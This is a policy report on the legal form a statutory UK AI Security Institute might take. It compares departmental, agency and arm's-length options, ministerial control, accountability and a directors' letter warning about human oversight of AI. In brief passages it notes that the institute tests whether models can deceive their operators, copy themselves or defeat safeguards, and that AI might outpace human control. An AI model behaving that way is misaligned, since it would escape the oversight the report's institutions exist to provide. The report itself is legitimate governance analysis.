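# The legal form of a statutory UK AI Security Institute: government directorate, executive agency or independent body

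## What the institute is now and what a statutory footing would change

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is the part of the British government that tests frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models, for dangerous abilities. It opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in February 2025. It is best known for pre-deployment testing, which means examining a model before its developer releases it. No Act of Parliament created AISI or gives it any tasks or powers. Ministers set it up, renamed it and moved it between departments by their own decision, and they could close it the same way.

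In 2024 the government promised AISI a "statutory footing", meaning that an Act would establish it or set its duties or powers. Any such Act would have to specify AISI's legal form. AISI could stay a unit inside a department, become an executive agency (a separately managed part of a department), become a body outside the departments with its own board, or merge into an existing regulator. The choice would affect how freely AISI could work, how secure its funding would be and how well Parliament could scrutinise it.

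### Testing by consent

AISI has more than 100 technical specialists, according to *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), a written statement to Parliament by Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which first housed AISI, founded it with a command paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). The paper gave staff the jobs of evaluating advanced AI systems, doing basic safety research, and sharing what they learn with governments, companies and the public. A command paper is a document that a minister presents to Parliament, and it does not make law.

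AISI evaluates an AI model by systematically testing whether it could give real help to someone planning a cyberattack or a biological weapon, whether its safeguards hold against a determined attacker, and whether it can deceive its operators or copy itself. By late April 2026 AISI had done this for over 30 models, according to a written answer to an MP (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). Two outside commentators, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release and add that several other national institutes now use Inspect, AISI's open-source testing software.

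DSIT said the state should do this work because nobody outside the companies could check the companies' own results, and because tests that touch on national security need secret knowledge that only governments hold. The need for secret knowledge matters to the choice of legal form, because a body that is more independent of ministers may also work less closely with the intelligence agencies.

AISI does not pass or fail the systems it tests. DSIT wrote in 2023 that AISI is not a regulator, would not label any system "safe" and would bear no responsibility for release decisions. If AISI tells a developer about a flaw, the developer decides what to do about it.

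AISI also cannot test an unreleased model unless the developer grants access, because the model sits on the developer's own computers. DSIT conceded in the founding paper that the institute's work would "depend on access to frontier AI systems". It said only that leading companies had pledged access to AISI's predecessor and that the government would seek the same for the new body. Before the July 2024 election, the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee voiced concern over accounts that AISI had failed to get access to some developers' models before release, Computer Weekly reported. In November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* called AISI's work invaluable and attributed it to voluntary cooperation and access to talent. It also warned that cooperation does not guarantee early sight of new models, disclosure of incidents,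 or any action when AISI and a company disagree about a risk.

### The promise of an Act

AISI grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government announced in April 2023 and turned into the institute that November. DSIT called the institute a new institution "established for the long-term", but its permanence depended on a ministerial commitment. The government deliberately set it up without involving Parliament. In October 2023, Rishi Sunak asked in the *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023) how anyone could write sensible laws for something "we don't yet fully understand", and offered expertise inside government instead.

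Labour came to power in July 2024 with a manifesto commitment to regulate the makers of the most powerful models. In a written statement, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (Kyle, 2024), the new Technology Secretary, Peter Kyle, set out plans for a bill that would place requirements on a small number of developers, but not on users of AI, and put AISI on a statutory footing with "a permanent remit" to make AI safer. He said a consultation would follow shortly.

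That first promise was to make the institute permanent, and it did not mention distance from ministers. Kyle went further at a *Financial Times* conference in November 2024. According to a news report preserved in Slashdot's *UK Will Legislate Against AI Risks in Next Year, Pledges Kyle*, he promised to turn AISI into an arm's-length body, the umbrella term for public bodies that work at some remove from ministers. The bill would also make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding, although Kyle thought the voluntary code was "working". The government's reply to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee was milder. According to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, the reply described the statutory footing as a way to strengthen AISI's *voluntary* collaboration with developers. The two accounts therefore leave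 it unclear whether the new body could insist on developers' cooperation or only ask for it.

In 2025 ministers stopped repeating it. In July an MP asked whether the government planned to give AISI statutory powers. The reply from Feryal Clark, a junior minister, did not mention AISI or powers (Clark, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). She wrote that most AI systems should be regulated "at the point of use", meaning by the existing regulator of whatever field the AI serves. In October a peer asked about "binding regulatory functions" for AISI. Answering for the government, Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, described the institute's research and repeated the point-of-use position.

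Neither minister answered the question. Kyle's bill was aimed at the handful of companies that build the strongest models, not at regulating AI at the point of use, and a policy for "most AI systems" leaves those models out. Neither minister withdrew the 2024 promise, but no Act has followed. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote that the UK still had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety.

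### A new department and 17 days without new models

Andy Burnham became Prime Minister in July 2026 and abolished DSIT the same month. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), a fact sheet of 22 July, lists where DSIT's work went. Telecoms and online safety moved to the culture department, and science and innovation to an enlarged business department. AISI, AI strategy and the job of getting the civil service to use AI moved to the Cabinet Office, which serves the Prime Minister and Cabinet. AISI's transfer takes up part of one sentence in the fact sheet. The fact sheet also announces an AI Taskforce to drive the government's overall strategy and "unlock the opportunities" of AI. Four months later, the footer of the AISI web page for de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), by the institute's two directors,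 still placed the institute within DSIT.

The weakness of testing by consent became public in September. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), citing a Politico story of 24 September, reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. An American official said that the US wanted to secure its own systems first and that these were American companies. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from AISI. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) cited a Telegraph report of 11 October that Washington had reversed the request. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the gap in access at 17 days, but that is the time between the two news reports, and Anthropic began withholding its model before the first.

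Independence would have made no difference in this episode, because the request went to the companies, and an arm's-length institute with no power over them would have waited just as long. A legal power to demand models might have helped, but the companies would have faced a British legal demand that conflicted with the wishes of their own government, and the developers of most of the strongest models have their headquarters in the United States and China. Diplomacy ended the interruption. Narayan told Parliament on 12 October that the government had spent weeks talking to the labs and to Washington to keep AISI's access.

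### The government's position in December 2026

Ministers now praise AISI, keep it in the Cabinet Office and hold legislation in reserve. "We will legislate wherever necessary," the AI minister said in October in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). According to the written statement of the same day, that covered stronger cyber defences for government, a plan for responding when AI agents cause serious harm, and possible changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the House of Lords. The measures listed at the time did not include a statute for AISI.

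A month earlier the government had refused to back a bill from the MP Alex Sobel to ban the development of superintelligent AI, while "exploring" narrower action on national security risks (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, described a government struggling to agree how far its rules should go. On 30 November Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI might outrun human control, citing the letter from AISI's directors. He proposed that the G20 countries reach an agreement in 2027 on principles that include independent verification of AI development (The Straits Times, 2026, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). Less than two weeks before he spoke, a report from the business committee had listed the "lack of statutory powers for model access"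 among ten gaps in the UK's framework. By convention the government has two months to reply to the report.

### Existence, duties and powers

People who call for AISI to be put on a statutory footing may want different things, because an Act can secure a body's existence, define its duties or give it powers, and can do any one of these without the others.

When an Act creates a body by name, ministers need authority from an Act to abolish it. The Act usually also gives the body legal personality, which lets it hold powers, own property and go to court in its own name. AISI has no legal personality, so if it signs an agreement with a developer, the British party is legally the government. In 2022 Parliament gave statutory status to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds high-risk science. Its Act sets out what the agency may do but gives it no power over any company.

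A statutory duty can fall on a minister. The Climate Change Act 2008, for example, requires the Secretary of State to lay before Parliament, at least every five years, an assessment of the risks that climate change poses to the UK. A similar clause could require a yearly assessment of frontier AI, which AISI's staff could write without any change to the institute's legal form. Without such a clause, a minister can redefine AISI's job in a speech. In 2023 DSIT listed biased outputs among the things AISI would evaluate, but in February 2025 Kyle told the Commons that the institute's work did not centre on deciding what counts as bias and never had (Parallel Parliament, *Monday 24th February 2025*, 2025).

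Powers let their holder compel other people, for instance to hand over a model for testing. The National Security and Investment Act 2021 allows the Secretary of State to demand information about company takeovers and to block them. A team of officials, the Investment Security Unit, does the work, but the Act gives the powers to the minister and does not mention the unit. The unit is therefore as easy to move as AISI, and Burnham moved it out of the Cabinet Office in the same reorganisation that brought AISI into it.

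Parliament could give a Cabinet Office minister the right to demand frontier models without changing AISI. It could also make AISI an independent corporation that still relies on developers' voluntary cooperation. Kyle's "permanent remit" of July 2024 covered AISI's existence and a duty, and the binding agreements of that November would have added something close to a power. The gap that the business committee identified in 2026 concerns only powers. Legal form matters more if the law grants powers. A minister who can demand one company's unreleased model and not another's will be suspected of choosing the company for political reasons, which is a reason to place the power at a distance from ministers.

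### Independence, funding security and accountability

This report compares the possible forms on three criteria that conflict with one another: independence from ministers, accountability and security of funding. The less a minister can direct a body, the less reasonable it is to hold the minister accountable for it, and if no one can cut the body's funding, Parliament cannot easily use that funding as leverage.

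**Independence** is the freedom to decide what to examine, what to conclude and what to publish without a minister's permission. Ministers often use the word to mean independence from AI companies, as when Narayan praises AISI's independent testing or DSIT describes evaluations as "independent of commercial pressures". AISI already has much of that, although it relies on the companies' goodwill for access. An arm's-length body would add independence from ministers, which AISI now has only as far as ministers allow. AISI has also gained more ties to the centre of government since the move. Jade Leung has been both its vice-chair and security adviser to the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce since September 2026 (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). That probably helps AISI's findings reach Burnham, but it makes the institute harder to distinguish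 from the government it advises.

**Funding security** is the likelihood that a body keeps its funding when a minister changes or the Treasury is short of money. In 2023 DSIT, a department that no longer exists, promised to maintain AISI's annual funding for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show it still needed that much.

**Accountability to Parliament** is the ability of MPs and peers to find out what a body does and make someone answer for it. A body outside the departments usually has a sponsor department, which funds it and answers for it in Parliament. AISI needs no sponsor because it is part of a department, and its minister answers for it directly. In principle, Parliament can have no more direct form of accountability, but the two questions of 2025 did not get an answer this way. Select committees also follow departments, and the committee that has just examined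 AISI's lack of powers formally scrutinises the business department, while AISI belongs to the Cabinet Office.

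## The legal forms a UK public body can take

AISI's legal form would determine how independent of ministers it is at the start. AISI is now a directorate, a unit within a government department, which is the least independent form. An executive agency is the next least independent. The next two forms are the non-departmental public body, which is the usual form for a body outside the departments, and the non-ministerial department, which is a government department run by a board or official instead of a minister. A public corporation gets most of its income from sales. The most independent form is a body that answers directly to Parliament, such as the National Audit Office (NAO), which audits government spending.

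The forms differ in who legally holds the powers and in who serves as accounting officer, the official who answers to Parliament for how a body spends public money. HM Treasury's *Framework document templates* (2022) and the Cabinet Office's *Classification Of Public Bodies* give the usual position on most of these points.

| Form | Who holds the powers | Legal personality | Staff | Accounting officer | Possible without an Act? |
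|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directorate | The minister | No | Civil servants | The department's permanent secretary (its top official) | Yes |
| Executive agency | The minister | No | Civil servants | The agency's chief executive | Yes |
| Non-departmental public body | The body itself | Usually | Usually not civil servants | The body's chief executive | Sometimes, as a company or an advisory committee |
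| Non-ministerial department | Its board or statutory head | Usually | Civil servants | Its chief executive | Yes, but an Act usually follows |
| Public corporation | The corporation | Yes | Usually not civil servants | Usually none | Sometimes, as a company |
| National Audit Office | The Comptroller and Auditor General, its head | Yes | Not civil servants | The Comptroller and Auditor General | No |

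AISI matches what the Cabinet Office calls an "office or taskforce", a distinct team that a minister can set up inside a department at will, sometimes with an outside chair. AISI has had a chair since its launch, when Ian Hogarth moved over from the taskforce that preceded it (Markson, 2023, *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*). The Cabinet Office generally expects such teams to last less than three years, and AISI passed three years in November 2026.

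An **executive agency** differs from a directorate more in how it is managed than in its legal status. It has a chief executive, publishes its own annual report and accounts, and usually has a board, which is advisory unless an Act gives it further functions. The Cabinet Office intends the form for carrying out a department's functions rather than advising on policy. A department can create an executive agency by administrative decision, and the Cabinet Office, AISI's new parent department, seems to be doing so. In July 2026 it announced a OneGov Delivery Agency to run recruitment, pensions and security vetting for the civil service at arm's length. The announcement did not specify a legal form, but Cabinet Office guidance discourages using the word "agency" for anything except an executive agency.

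Unlike a directorate or executive agency, a **non-departmental public body** is usually a legal person separate from the Crown, created by an Act that gives it powers in its own name. The minister appoints its chair and non-executive members, usually sets a strategic framework and answers for the body in Parliament, but does not run it from day to day. If AISI became one, its staff would probably leave the civil service. Three older bodies of this type, including the Health and Safety Executive, have Crown status and employ civil servants, but the Cabinet Office does not want any more of these. The government could also register AISI as a company without an Act. AISI could then sign testing agreements in its own name, but it would still need developers' consent.

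A **non-ministerial department**, such as HM Revenue & Customs or the Food Standards Agency, employs civil servants and gets its money directly from Parliament, where a minister from another department speaks for it. *Managing Public Money*, the Treasury's rulebook, recommends this form for organisations "of some size" with professional functions, but calls it "rarely the right solution" because Parliament worries about losing accountability. AISI has about a hundred technical specialists, which is small for a non-ministerial department.

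A **public corporation** must cover more than half its production costs by selling goods or services at economically significant prices. AISI would qualify only if developers paid for most of its testing. The term is distinct from "statutory corporation", which means any body that an Act incorporates, including the communications regulator, Ofcom.

The **NAO** is outside the government. The Comptroller and Auditor General is an officer of the House of Commons with a statutory right to see the papers of the bodies the NAO audits. Parliament needed the NAO to be independent of ministers because it examines their departments. AISI mostly examines companies and gives the results to ministers, so the case for giving it the NAO's legal form is weak.

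Parliament can also create a post instead of an organisation. A statutory office holder may work inside a department, with departmental staff and no separate budget, and still hold legal duties personally. An Act could therefore leave AISI in the Cabinet Office and make one person in it legally responsible for assessing frontier models.

### The Carltona principle

In a directorate or an executive agency, the powers belong to the minister, but officials use most of them. *Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works* (1943) allows this. An official had requisitioned a factory under a minister's power, though the minister never considered the matter, and the owners sued and lost. Lord Greene reasoned in the Court of Appeal that ministers have too many functions to attend to in person. An official's decision is therefore legally the minister's own, without any formal delegation, and the minister must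 answer for it in Parliament.

The principle covers executive agencies too. In the High Court's *Castle v Crown Prosecution Service* (2014), a driver appealed against a speeding conviction, arguing that the temporary limit was void because a team leader at the Highways Agency had signed the order, while the Act gave the power to the Secretary of State. The judges looked at the document setting out the agency's relationship with its department, found that the Secretary of State was accountable to Parliament for the agency, and treated its decisions as the minister's. They also quoted an earlier judge's caution that a government could set up an agency so far from a minister that the minister could no longer answer for it, in which case the principle might fail.

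Ministers must make some serious decisions personally. In *R v Adams (Northern Ireland)* (2020), the UK Supreme Court quashed Gerry Adams's convictions for trying to escape from detention in the 1970s, because a junior minister had signed the detention order and nobody could show that the Secretary of State had considered it personally. Lord Kerr looked at the structure and wording of the legislation and at how serious the consequences were. He also doubted that courts should presume that the Carltona principle applies, which lets junior ministers and officials exercise a Secretary of State's powers. According to Policy Exchange's *Misjudging Parliament's reversal of the Supreme Court's judgment in R v Adams*, Parliament legislated in 2023 to reverse the ruling, and ministers later proposed to repeal that legislation. The limits of the principle are therefore still in dispute.

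If an Act let a Cabinet Office minister demand access to unreleased models, the Carltona principle would probably allow AISI's staff to send the demands in the minister's name, whether AISI was a directorate or an executive agency. An order to stop a launch would be more serious, and a developer might challenge one that the minister had not personally considered. The Act could avoid this dispute by clearly stating who could make the order. Staff acting under the Carltona principle have no power of their own, so the minister can take any decision back from them. Staff of a non-departmental public body use that body's powers and do not act as the minister.

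### The framework document

The judges in *Castle* relied on a framework document, in which a department and an arm's-length body agree how the department will monitor the body's strategy, spending and performance. HM Treasury must approve each framework document and publishes seven templates. A body that departs from its template has to list and explain the changes.

An executive agency usually has no founding Act, so its framework document is the main text governing its relationship with ministers. A non-departmental public body's framework document has to follow its founding Act, and a non-ministerial department's is much shorter. If AISI became an agency, its framework document could promise that it may publish findings without a minister's clearance, but a later minister could seek to have that promise rewritten without going to Parliament. The Treasury also lets a small agency do without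 outside board members, which would leave AISI's chief executive with fewer allies in a dispute.

### How the Cabinet Office classifies a body

The Cabinet Office sorts arm's-length bodies into three classes: executive agencies, non-departmental public bodies and non-ministerial departments. It classifies them mainly by how much freedom from ministerial control they need to do their jobs. Officials first ask whether the state needs to perform the function, whether an existing body already does something similar, and whether the work could pay for itself commercially. If the function belongs in central government, they ask whether a department should run it directly.

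A function that leaves the direct control of a department must pass at least one of three tests. The Cabinet Office's *The Approvals Process for the Creation of New Arm's-Length Bodies* (2018) sets them out:

1. Is it a technical function that needs external expertise?
2. Does it need to be, and be seen to be, delivered with "absolute political impartiality"?
3. Does it need to be delivered independently of ministers "to establish facts and/or figures with integrity"?

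AISI probably passes the first test, the need for specialist expertise, because few civil servants can test a frontier model for dangerous abilities. Markson reported that when the institute opened, the government gave it the research and testing, while the department kept the policy work on AI in public services. But AISI hired its specialists while it was a directorate, so its need for expertise does not show that it has to stop being one.

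It is harder to judge whether AISI's work requires impartiality. A finding about one company's model can help its rivals, and the government that receives the finding also wants AI companies to invest in Britain. But AISI passes no verdict on any model, and ministers have a legitimate say in which national security threats it looks for. Its staffing has not suggested strict separation from ministers either. Until the end of September 2026, according to the Cabinet Office, Jade Leung was both AISI's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's Adviser on AI. The case for impartiality would be much stronger if Parliament gave AISI the power to demand models or delay their launch.

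AISI fits the third test best, since it mainly produces measurements of what models can do. Parliament gave the Office for Budget Responsibility, which makes the official economic forecasts, its independence for a similar reason. Whether AISI needs the same independence depends on who relies on its results. Ministers who want confidential advice already have reason to want it accurate. Foreign governments and the public cannot see the raw results, and would have more reason to trust a published finding if they knew no minister could have changed it. AISI serves both audiences, and its case for independence grows stronger as it publishes more.

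A proposed body must do more than pass a test, because the government treats a new arm's-length body as a last resort. Officials must first consider leaving the work where it is, giving it to an existing body, or setting up something temporary. The Institute for Government's *When should public bodies exist* (2023) argues that ministers should use a public body when it is the most suitable option, even if a less suitable one is available. It calls the last-resort rule "at best distracting" and says the rule contributed to the abolition of useful bodies such as the Audit Commission, which oversaw the auditing of local councils. Under the Institute for Government's approach, the fact that AISI already works as a directorate would be a weaker reason not to create a new body.

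### Approval, and a separate classification for the national accounts

Approval of a new arm's-length body takes twelve steps. Officials in the sponsoring department draft the proposal and test it against the alternatives. Cabinet Office officials check the classification, and the department writes a full business case, including costs. Its minister then seeks approval from Cabinet Office ministers and the Chief Secretary to the Treasury, the minister in charge of public spending. They must agree before anyone announces the body. If the government followed this rule, Peter Kyle had these ministers' approval before he promised an arm's-length AISI in November 2024.

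The process had not changed by March 2026, when the Cabinet Office minister Anna Turley answered an MP's question, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Arms Length Bodies* (2026). She added that ministers were judging new bodies by the principles of the review of existing bodies they had announced in April 2025. Since AISI's move, the Cabinet Office would be both the department requesting the new body and one of the two that must approve it. The 2018 guidance also requires new bodies to locate at least 60 miles from Whitehall unless they can prove a business need for London, where AISI has its headquarters. A new body has its first review about 18 to 24 months after it starts running, under *Setting Up a New Arm's-Length Body (ALB)*, the government's guide to the stage after approval.

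These steps do not require an Act, but a body that needs compulsory powers also needs Parliament to pass a bill, which ministers' approval does not guarantee.

The Office for National Statistics (ONS) classifies bodies separately, for the national accounts. It looks at who controls a body's general policy, for example by appointing its leaders or attaching conditions to its funding, and at whether the body supports itself through market sales. It places public bodies in central government, local government or public corporations. This classification affects how the government counts a body's spending, but not the body's legal powers. An AISI that depended on public money would almost certainly be classified as central government, however independent its board was.

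### A dangerous finding four days before a launch

Suppose AISI finds that a new model can guide a novice through a serious attack on hospital computers, and the developer plans to release it in four days anyway. AISI's leaders want to warn the public, but the minister wants them to stay silent, perhaps because a warning would tell attackers what to try. Assume that AISI's agreement with the developer allows publication and that, as now, nobody has the power to stop the launch, so the dispute is only about the warning.

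If AISI is a directorate, the minister decides, and only the Prime Minister or the Cabinet could overrule the minister. The directors can argue, go to the permanent secretary or resign, but the Civil Service Code forbids them to disclose official information without authority. MPs could ask about the matter later, but only if they had heard of it.

An **executive agency** would have the same legal position but a slightly stronger bargaining position. Its chief executive could point to any promise about publication in the framework document, and the minister might have to break that promise in public, but could still do so. The chief executive's role as accounting officer would not help much, because it covers the use of public money and not the suppression of a warning.

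A **non-departmental public body** with a statutory function of publishing its findings could issue the warning on its board's decision alone. The minister could try to persuade the chair, but could overrule the board only if the Act allowed ministers to give binding instructions, called directions, on that subject. The minister would still have a say in the chair's reappointment and the next budget, and a cautious board might take both into account.

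At a **non-ministerial department**, the board or statutory head would make the decisions, and no minister would be in charge of the staff. This protection from ministerial control is strongest if an Act sets out the head's functions. If the Prime Minister created the department by administrative decision alone, they could also reorganise it, though almost certainly not within four days.

The board of a **public corporation** would also decide whether to publish a warning, subject to any rights its Act or articles of association gave the minister as owner. If the corporation earned most of its income by testing models, the pressure to stay silent might instead be commercial, because it would be warning the public about a paying customer.

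A **body answerable to Parliament** would be the hardest to silence, because its head could report to the House of Commons and no minister could forbid it. But it would be slow to publish if it worked like the NAO, which normally agrees the facts of a report with the department concerned first. That takes much longer than four days.

Parliament could change any of these outcomes through the wording of an Act. If the Act required the Cabinet Office minister to publish serious findings within 48 hours, withholding them for longer would be unlawful even if AISI remained a directorate. An Act could also create an independent board but require the minister's consent before it published anything, leaving the board no freer to issue the warning than AISI's directors are now.

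## Keeping the institute inside a department

Parliament could keep AISI in a department and give compulsory powers over frontier models to "the Secretary of State", whose officials would use them under the Carltona principle. In law that phrase means any of the secretaries of state, so the powers would not be tied to one department. The National Security and Investment Act 2021, which covers company takeovers, works this way. It is the closest precedent for AISI, because officials working under it also use secret intelligence to advise ministers on private technology.

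### Screening takeovers, from notification to annual report

Anyone acquiring more than 25% of a company in certain sensitive fields, including AI, must notify the government and wait for approval. If the deal completes without approval, it is void, so the buyer does not legally own what it paid for. Other buyers can notify voluntarily, and the government has up to five years after a deal to call it in if nobody notified it.

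Officials in the Investment Security Unit then examine the deal, drawing on other departments and the intelligence agencies. The government has 30 working days to clear it or call it in for a full assessment. The assessment takes up to 30 more working days, and the government can add another 45, or longer if the buyer agrees. Meanwhile, the government can freeze the deal and compel companies to produce documents or witnesses.

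The Secretary of State can block a deal or attach conditions to it by making a "final order". To do so, they must be satisfied that the deal probably creates a national security risk, and must reasonably consider the order necessary and proportionate. In July 2022 Kwasi Kwarteng, then Business Secretary, became the first to block a deal outright when he stopped the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company.

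A company that objects can ask the High Court for judicial review, normally within 28 days. The judge decides only whether the minister acted lawfully. The investment firm LetterOne went to court after the government ordered it to sell Upp, a small broadband company, because of the firm's Russian connections. LetterOne argued that the order was disproportionate and the process unfair. It lost in 2024, when the court gave great weight to the minister's judgement of the risk.

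The Secretary of State must report to Parliament every year. The 2024–25 report recorded more than 1,100 notifications and 17 final orders. The government also publishes a short notice of each final order, but can leave out sensitive details. MPs can therefore see how often ministers intervene, but not whether a minister cleared a risky deal against officials' advice.

A version of the takeover regime for AI would require a developer to notify the government before releasing a model above some level of capability. AISI would test the model, and a minister would decide whether to impose conditions. The takeover regime's timetable would not carry over well. It allows 30 working days, and a full assessment can take several months, which is too slow for how often developers now release new models. A regime for models would need much shorter deadlines or continuous access during development.

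The second is the penalty. Buyers come forward because a void deal would deny them secure ownership under British law. Parliament cannot usefully void the release of a model, so it would have to rely on fines or on restricting sales in Britain. A developer based in California might accept either if the British market mattered less to it than an early launch.

### A product regulator and a cyber security centre

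The Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS) shows that a unit of civil servants can act as a regulator without being a separate legal body. The government created it in 2018 inside the business department, where it oversees the safety of most consumer goods alongside local trading standards officers. Product safety regulations list the Secretary of State among the enforcing authorities, and OPSS staff use the Secretary of State's powers. By early 2024 they had ordered online marketplaces to stop selling an e-bike battery linked to fires.

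OPSS belongs to the department that promotes British business, much as AISI belongs to a government that promotes AI. But most of the companies OPSS deals with have little political influence, and a minister gains nothing by protecting the seller of a dangerous battery. AISI deals with a few developers whose chief executives speak to the Prime Minister. OPSS is therefore good evidence that officials can enforce technical rules from inside a department, but weaker evidence that they could enforce them against companies the government is courting.

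The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, and has no founding Act of its own. It works within the functions that the Intelligence Services Act 1994 gives GCHQ, under the Foreign Secretary's authority. It advises companies and the public but does not regulate them. Being part of GCHQ gives its staff access to secret intelligence about attackers, and it still publishes warnings under its own name. For example, The Straits Times reported that the NCSC had said Britain should prepare for an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years.

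The 1994 Act also protects GCHQ's director in ways that Parliament could copy for AISI without moving it out of government. The director must ensure that the agency does nothing to further the interests of a British political party, and may report to the Prime Minister at any time on any matter relating to its work. AISI's directors have direct access to the Prime Minister today, but no Act guarantees it. Moving AISI into GCHQ would be harder to justify, because AISI publishes much of its research and works with foreign institutes and academics, while GCHQ is largely exempt from freedom of information law.

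### Speed, intelligence and a minister who answers for the decision

Using an existing unit is quick. The National Security and Investment Act became law in April 2021, and its takeover regime was running by January 2022. AISI already has specialists, testing software and working relationships with developers. Ministers would not have to take a new body through the twelve-step approval process or move staff out of the civil service. A minister who wanted powers over frontier models within a year would probably choose this form for its speed alone.

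Closeness to ministers also helps in an emergency. AISI's findings can reach the Prime Minister in a day. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), a transcript from the MP who chairs the business committee, records Burnham describing a warning from AISI that had arrived the day before. In the same week, Burnham created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Civil servants can brief such a committee on secret matters as a routine part of their job. An outside body with the right clearances could do the same, but it would need an invitation.

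There is also a constitutional argument that someone voters can remove should decide whether to stop a model's release, because doing so could cost a company billions of pounds, anger the American government and deprive British users of something valuable. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote in *Guardrails for growth* that decisions about which risks society should accept must rest with government, accountable to Parliament. The committee wants stronger powers, including a power to halt deployment, but its argument is compatible with a minister holding them.

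The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues instead that AISI should become an independent, technical arm's-length body and should not become a regulator. The takeover model would avoid making AISI a regulator, since AISI would assess and the minister would decide, but it would not make AISI an independent arm's-length body.

### Advising the ministers who want the investment

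The main argument against this form is that the minister who receives AISI's warnings about a company may also want that company's money. The AI Taskforce, which works alongside AISI in the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, has a remit to transform public services and "unlock growth". Patrick Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser, chairs it and reports directly to Burnham, according to the press release *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026). The taskforce reports to the Cabinet Secretary, Antonia Romeo, and to Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister.

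Narayan also has a post in the business department. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee addressed him at both departments in September, and both published his October speech on AI safety. Ministers told the committee in a letter that the business department still handles AI growth and infrastructure, according to MLex's *UK govt details unfinished transfers after scrapping tech ministry* (2026). The minister who speaks for AI safety therefore also works in the department that wants data centres built.

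In a conflict like this, a minister rarely needs to suppress a finding, because they can ask for another week of checks or decide that the result is too uncertain to act on, and may do so sincerely. AISI's staff can object in private but cannot publish against the minister's wishes. Unless Parliament required ministers to disclose AISI's advice, nobody outside would know that the staff had objected. Developers might suspect politics whenever a minister delayed one company's launch and not a rival's, even if AISI's tests justified the difference.

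Parliament can question AISI's staff, but there are limits on what they can say. AISI appeared before the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 13 October, on a panel with senior officials, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Under the Osmotherly Rules, the government's rules for such hearings, civil servants give evidence on behalf of ministers and under their directions. AISI's staff can therefore explain a test result, but they are not supposed to tell MPs that the minister ignored it.

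Moving AISI out of a department would not remove every conflict of interest. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, took a senior role at Anthropic while intending to remain chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Chi Onwurah, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in the committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter to Narayan. ARIA has its own Act and board, and the conflict she described came from who sat on that board. A directorate's staff would at least be subject to civil service rules on outside jobs.

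### The letter of 29 November

The best test so far of keeping the institute inside a department came on 29 November 2026, when AISI's two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, sent Burnham a frank warning that few governments trying to attract the AI industry would welcome. They wrote that, unless something changes, AI may improve more quickly than people's capacity to supervise it, though they stressed that they were far from certain. Of current safety techniques, they wrote that "there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems".

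The next day, Burnham read two passages aloud to the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of the Commons select committees, and promised to release the rest. The Prime Minister's Office published the four-page letter that afternoon, and AISI posted it on its own website. A unit of civil servants had given the head of government an uncomfortable assessment, and the public could read it within about a day. An independent body would have struggled to get more attention for its warning.

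But the Prime Minister decided to make the letter public. His office wrote that he had "asked" AISI to publish it, and he told MPs that he would publish it himself. Publication also suited him, as he used the letter to introduce four principles for AI safety and support his call for a G20 agreement. The letter shows that AISI can give frank advice and that a Prime Minister who agrees with that advice will publish it. It is not evidence of what happens to letters a Prime Minister would rather not release, because nobody outside government would know about them.

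A small confusion in the coverage shows another drawback of sending a warning through a politician. The Straits Times, carrying a Reuters report, attributed to the letter the claim that AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". In Byrne's transcript, those are Burnham's own words, added after he finished quoting the letter. The directors were more cautious, calling the extent of the trend "highly uncertain". Readers could check what the letter said because it was public, but if Burnham had only described it, they would have had to rely on his version.

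If ministers want to keep AISI in a department and still make its warnings credible, they could promise to publish its formal letters within a fixed time, whether or not they agree with them. A later Prime Minister could drop the promise, but would have to do so openly.

### The Cabinet Office compared with DSIT

AISI's first host, DSIT, had a Secretary of State in Cabinet responsible only for science and technology. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) reports that Gavin Freeguard, a former programme director at the Institute for Government, listed low morale, constant restructuring and too much deference to American technology companies among DSIT's problems. If that last criticism is fair, AISI lost little independence when it left DSIT.

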